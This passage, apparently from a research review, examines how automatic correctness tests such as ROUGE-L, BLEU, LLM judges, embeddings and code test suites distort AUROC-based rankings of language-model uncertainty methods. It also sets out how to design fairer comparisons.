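Suppose the reference answer is "1923" and the test accepts answers with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.5. The answer "The bridge opened in 1923" contains the whole reference, but only one of the answer's five words matches, so it scores 0.33 and fails. It would pass with a cut-off of 0.3, which is also common, but "The bridge was opened to traffic in 1923" would still fail with a score of 0.22. If the reference is instead the sentence "The bridge opened in 1923", the wrong answer "The bridge opened in 1932" scores 0.8 and passes.

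In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that widely used code for BLEU returns zero when either text has fewer than four words. The answer "1923" is then marked wrong even when the reference is "1923". Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have one or two words.

Language models prompted to judge correctness agree with people better than ROUGE does. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected four human verdicts on each of 450 short answers. A prompted judge and AlignScore came closest to the human verdicts, while the results for ROUGE-L and sentence embeddings depended heavily on the cut-off score for counting an answer as correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that ROUGE missed many hallucinations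 that people and a judge caught. Its 200 test cases were chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so they exaggerate how often the two disagree in ordinary use.

In a check of 100 answers for *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a person disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6%. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a judge all acceptable for short answers, but found correctness much harder to determine for long ones. One person did that check, using 50 pairs of answers per dataset.

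### Choosing a test that favours a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could raise a method's ranking by choosing the correctness test. They ranked 14 uncertainty scores on question-answering datasets, first using labels from several judges and then using whichever test and cut-off most favoured each score. The table shows how often some of the scores reached the top three.

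| Score | Several judges | Most favourable test |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the whole greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

A score picked at random would reach the top three 21% of the time. With a favourable test, the surprise of a single token and even a simple token count look like some of the better methods. The exact increases are uncertain. The figures for judges are all multiples of 1/16 and some of the others are not, so the two columns may cover slightly different sets of experiments.

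On two datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings differed mainly by whether judges or word-overlap tests were used to decide correctness. The study didn't include VR or VRO, so it doesn't show how much a favourable test could raise their rankings.

### Random mistakes and shared bias

Mistakes in the labels do different kinds of damage depending on whether they are related to the uncertainty score. Suppose first that they are unrelated. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. A formula in Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to:

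$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a+b-1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

Random labelling mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same on average as long as *a* + *b* is above 1. These mistakes lower AUROC more when the model being tested is accurate. If half the answers are right and the test mislabels 10% at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. If 90% of the answers are right, the same error rate lowers it to 0.65, because half of the answers marked wrong are then right.

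A shared bias can change the ranking. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half the answers in each group are long. The correctness test rejects 20 of the long right answers and accepts 20 of the short wrong ones.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 50 | 50 |
| Actually wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Marked right | 70 | 30 |
| Marked wrong | 30 | 70 |

An "uncertainty score" based only on whether an answer is long has a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Measured with these labels, its AUROC is 0.70. A real detector whose scores are unrelated to length drops from a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.68, so it ranks below the length score. If the test had made its 40 mistakes at random, the length score's AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

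Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for biased labels, but it understates this effect. It assumes that a mislabelled answer is equally likely to score above or below a correctly labelled one. In the example, the mislabelled right answers are all long, so the length score ranks them as more uncertain than most other right answers. The formula gives 0.60 instead of 0.70.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in practice with eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets. ROUGE-L penalises extra words, so it tends to give long answers lower scores, and the probability of a whole answer also tends to fall with length. Answer length alone was competitive with the uncertainty methods when the correctness labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when they came from judges. A version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the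 answer avoids the length penalty, but a model could pass it by listing several guesses.

Length can also be a real sign of error. In the ranking by Ielanskyi and colleagues, it reached the top three in 31% of experiments even when the labels came from several judges, so removing its influence altogether could discard useful information. Reporting length as a baseline lets readers see how much a more elaborate score adds.

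### Rankings with human labels

Ilia and Aziz labelled answers from four small models by hand and compared seven uncertainty scores using both these labels and automatic ones. One score, semantic confidence, is the share of ten samples that don't contradict the served answer. Subtracting it from 1 gives VRO with a distance of 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise.

The next table shows the AUROC of two scores for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, with each score's average rank among the seven in brackets. Good tests had an F1 above 0.7 against the human labels, and weak tests had an F1 below 0.3.

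| Score | Human labels | Good tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence | 0.82 (1) | 0.74 (1.5) | 0.71 (6.3) |
| Entropy of exact texts | 0.67 (7) | 0.62 (6.0) | 0.96 (1.3) |

Weak correctness tests nearly reverse the ranking, probably because the test and the entropy measure favour the same answer format. Entropy of exact texts is low when the model repeats a bare name, and a strict matching test also favours a bare name. When the model answers in full sentences whose wording varies, entropy is high and the answers fail the test, even if they are right. Random mistakes can't explain the reversal, because they would pull 0.67 towards 0.5, not up to 0.96.

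Ilia and Aziz found that automatic labels usually lowered the best scores most. Random labelling mistakes alone would cause some of this, since a score far above 0.5 has further to fall. The human ranking is also based on only 100 answers for each combination of model and dataset, and it varies between models. Semantic confidence was the worst of the seven for both Llama models on TriviaQA.

A correctness test that agreed well with human labels didn't necessarily rank the uncertainty scores well. Among tests with similar F1 values, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. F1 reflects how many mistakes a test makes, but not whether they fall on answers that a given score rates as certain or uncertain. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether human and automatic labels lead to the same ranking of uncertainty scores.

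### What several judges can fix

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges that differ in model, prompt and random draw, and averaging the AUROCs computed from each judge's labels. When only one judge was used, the AUROC could vary between judges with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halved this deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The labelling for all their experiments cost around $40.

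The standard deviation halved because the calculation drew judges' results at random with replacement and averaged them. Averaging four independent draws always has this effect, even if every judge makes the same systematic mistake, so a small spread between judges doesn't show that their average is right.

They also propose tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, such as writing code that must pass tests or text that must meet stated constraints. On the constrained texts, only the largest judges with an adapted prompt came close to the exact ranking. The other judges made errors because a correct text could have entirely different content from the reference.

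Two other proposed tests don't use correctness labels. One checks whether the score is higher for questions designed to have no answer. The other checks whether it rises as more words are shuffled in the passage a question is about. Both test whether a score responds to unfamiliar or damaged input, so they can't show whether a finer distance measure helps detect a wrong date.

Ielanskyi and colleagues combine the results of many experiments using chess-style Elo ratings. They compare two methods at a time on a randomly chosen combination of model and dataset, and the method with the better result gains points. A method with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of winning a comparison. No method led on every kind of task, and simple scores were often competitive outside question answering. Elo ratings don't account for the size of a win, so winning by 0.001 counts as much as winning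 by 0.2. Any bias in the labels also biases the ratings.

### Cosine distance graded by cosine distance

Huang and colleagues found that cosine distance beats task-specific distances on language tasks, but shared bias may explain part of this result. They graded each answer by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the reference, and cosine distance was also computed from embeddings. They had a good reason not to grade by word overlap, since free-form answers are often longer than the references. But their choice may have favored cosine distance over the task-specific distances, which were all based on word overlap.

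VRO compares the served answer with the samples, and the grade compares it with the reference. If the served answer opens with a long greeting, its embedding may move away from those of the samples and the reference. The uncertainty score then rises and the grade falls, although the facts haven't changed. This effect should be weaker for VR, which doesn't use the served answer. In the published correlations, the average advantage of cosine distance is indeed larger for VRO (0.157) than for VR (0.118). This is weak evidence for the effect, because a better distance might help VRO more for other reasons.

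This explanation is an inference from the study's design, and no experiment has isolated the effect. Some evidence points the other way. On the summaries that Nguyen and colleagues tested, word overlap still outperformed embedding distance even when they used BERTScore, which is itself based on embeddings, to grade the summaries.

A direct check would keep the answers, samples and uncertainty scores, but have people grade whether each answer is factually correct. If cosine distance kept its lead, using the same kind of measure for uncertainty and grading probably had little effect on the ranking. If the lead largely disappeared, the original grades probably produced much of it. The human grades would have to be reliable, since random mistakes would also shrink the lead. The same answers could also be graded by word overlap. If word-overlap distances then ranked first, each kind of distance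 would do best when the grades were based on the same kind of measure.

The embedding grades are also poorly suited to studying subtle errors. The sentence encoder that Hoche and colleagues tested responded far more to a change of format than to a changed fact. If the grading encoder behaved similarly, many answers with a wrong date received better grades than correct answers in a different format, and the correlations on language tasks provide little evidence about whether any distance detects wrong dates.

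### Test suites have gaps too

Running a program against tests gives more reliable labels, because the result doesn't depend on how the code is written. If the tests are correct, a failure proves that the program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass. The function that uses `<=` instead of `<` passes every test in which no number equals the limit. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes ten random tests about 90% of the time.

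The resulting labeling mistakes all mark incorrect programs as correct, and they mostly affect programs with subtle faults. An experiment on subtle errors therefore loses some of its most important cases. Worse, when a detector correctly gives such a program a high uncertainty score, the result is counted as a false alarm.

Behavioural scores can miss the same faults as the labels if the inputs for comparing programs come from the benchmark's own tests, as they did in the experiments by He and colleagues and by Valentin and colleagues. If neither the comparison inputs nor the grading tests trigger a fault, the programs seem to agree and the served program passes, so the experiment counts a missed error as a success. This overlap could partly explain why the AUROC fell when He and colleagues generated inputs from the task description instead, although those inputs may also have been less suitable.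 Regrading the same programs with a larger, separately written test suite would help separate the two explanations.

### A fair test of a finer distance

A fair test needs labels that don't depend on either of the distances it compares. If a language model decides whether two samples agree, a different one should judge the served answer. If an encoder was trained on one judge's verdicts, as in the work of Hoche and colleagues, the test labels should come from another source, because the encoder may have learned the judge's mistakes. People should label some of the answers to check whether the finer distance gains as much with human labels as with automatic ones. In the experiments by Ilia and Aziz, a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

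Several judges from different model families should label the rest. Reporting the gain under each judge, as well as the average, would show whether it depends on a single judge.

The gain also needs a confidence interval. An AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about ±0.10 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and about ±0.03 with 500 of each. Because both distances use the same answers, the researcher can repeatedly resample the questions and recompute the difference between the two AUROCs. This usually gives a narrower interval for the gain than combining the two separate intervals. Resampling the judges as well would include the uncertainty in the labels.

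Finally, researchers should split the results by the severity of the error. For text, one group could contain answers with a single wrong name, number or date, and another could contain answers that miss the question entirely. For code, researchers could take the programs that run and group them by the share of tests they fail. They should then calculate a separate AUROC for each group of errors, using the same set of right answers each time. Errors that every sample repeats should go in a separate group.

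The overall AUROC is an average over all the wrong answers, so it can hide a large improvement on a small group. If subtle errors make up 10% of all errors and a finer distance raises their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.80, that adds only 0.02 to the overall figure. Researchers could easily dismiss that as noise, even though the distance worked as intended. The test set therefore needs enough subtle errors to give a narrow confidence interval for their AUROC alone.
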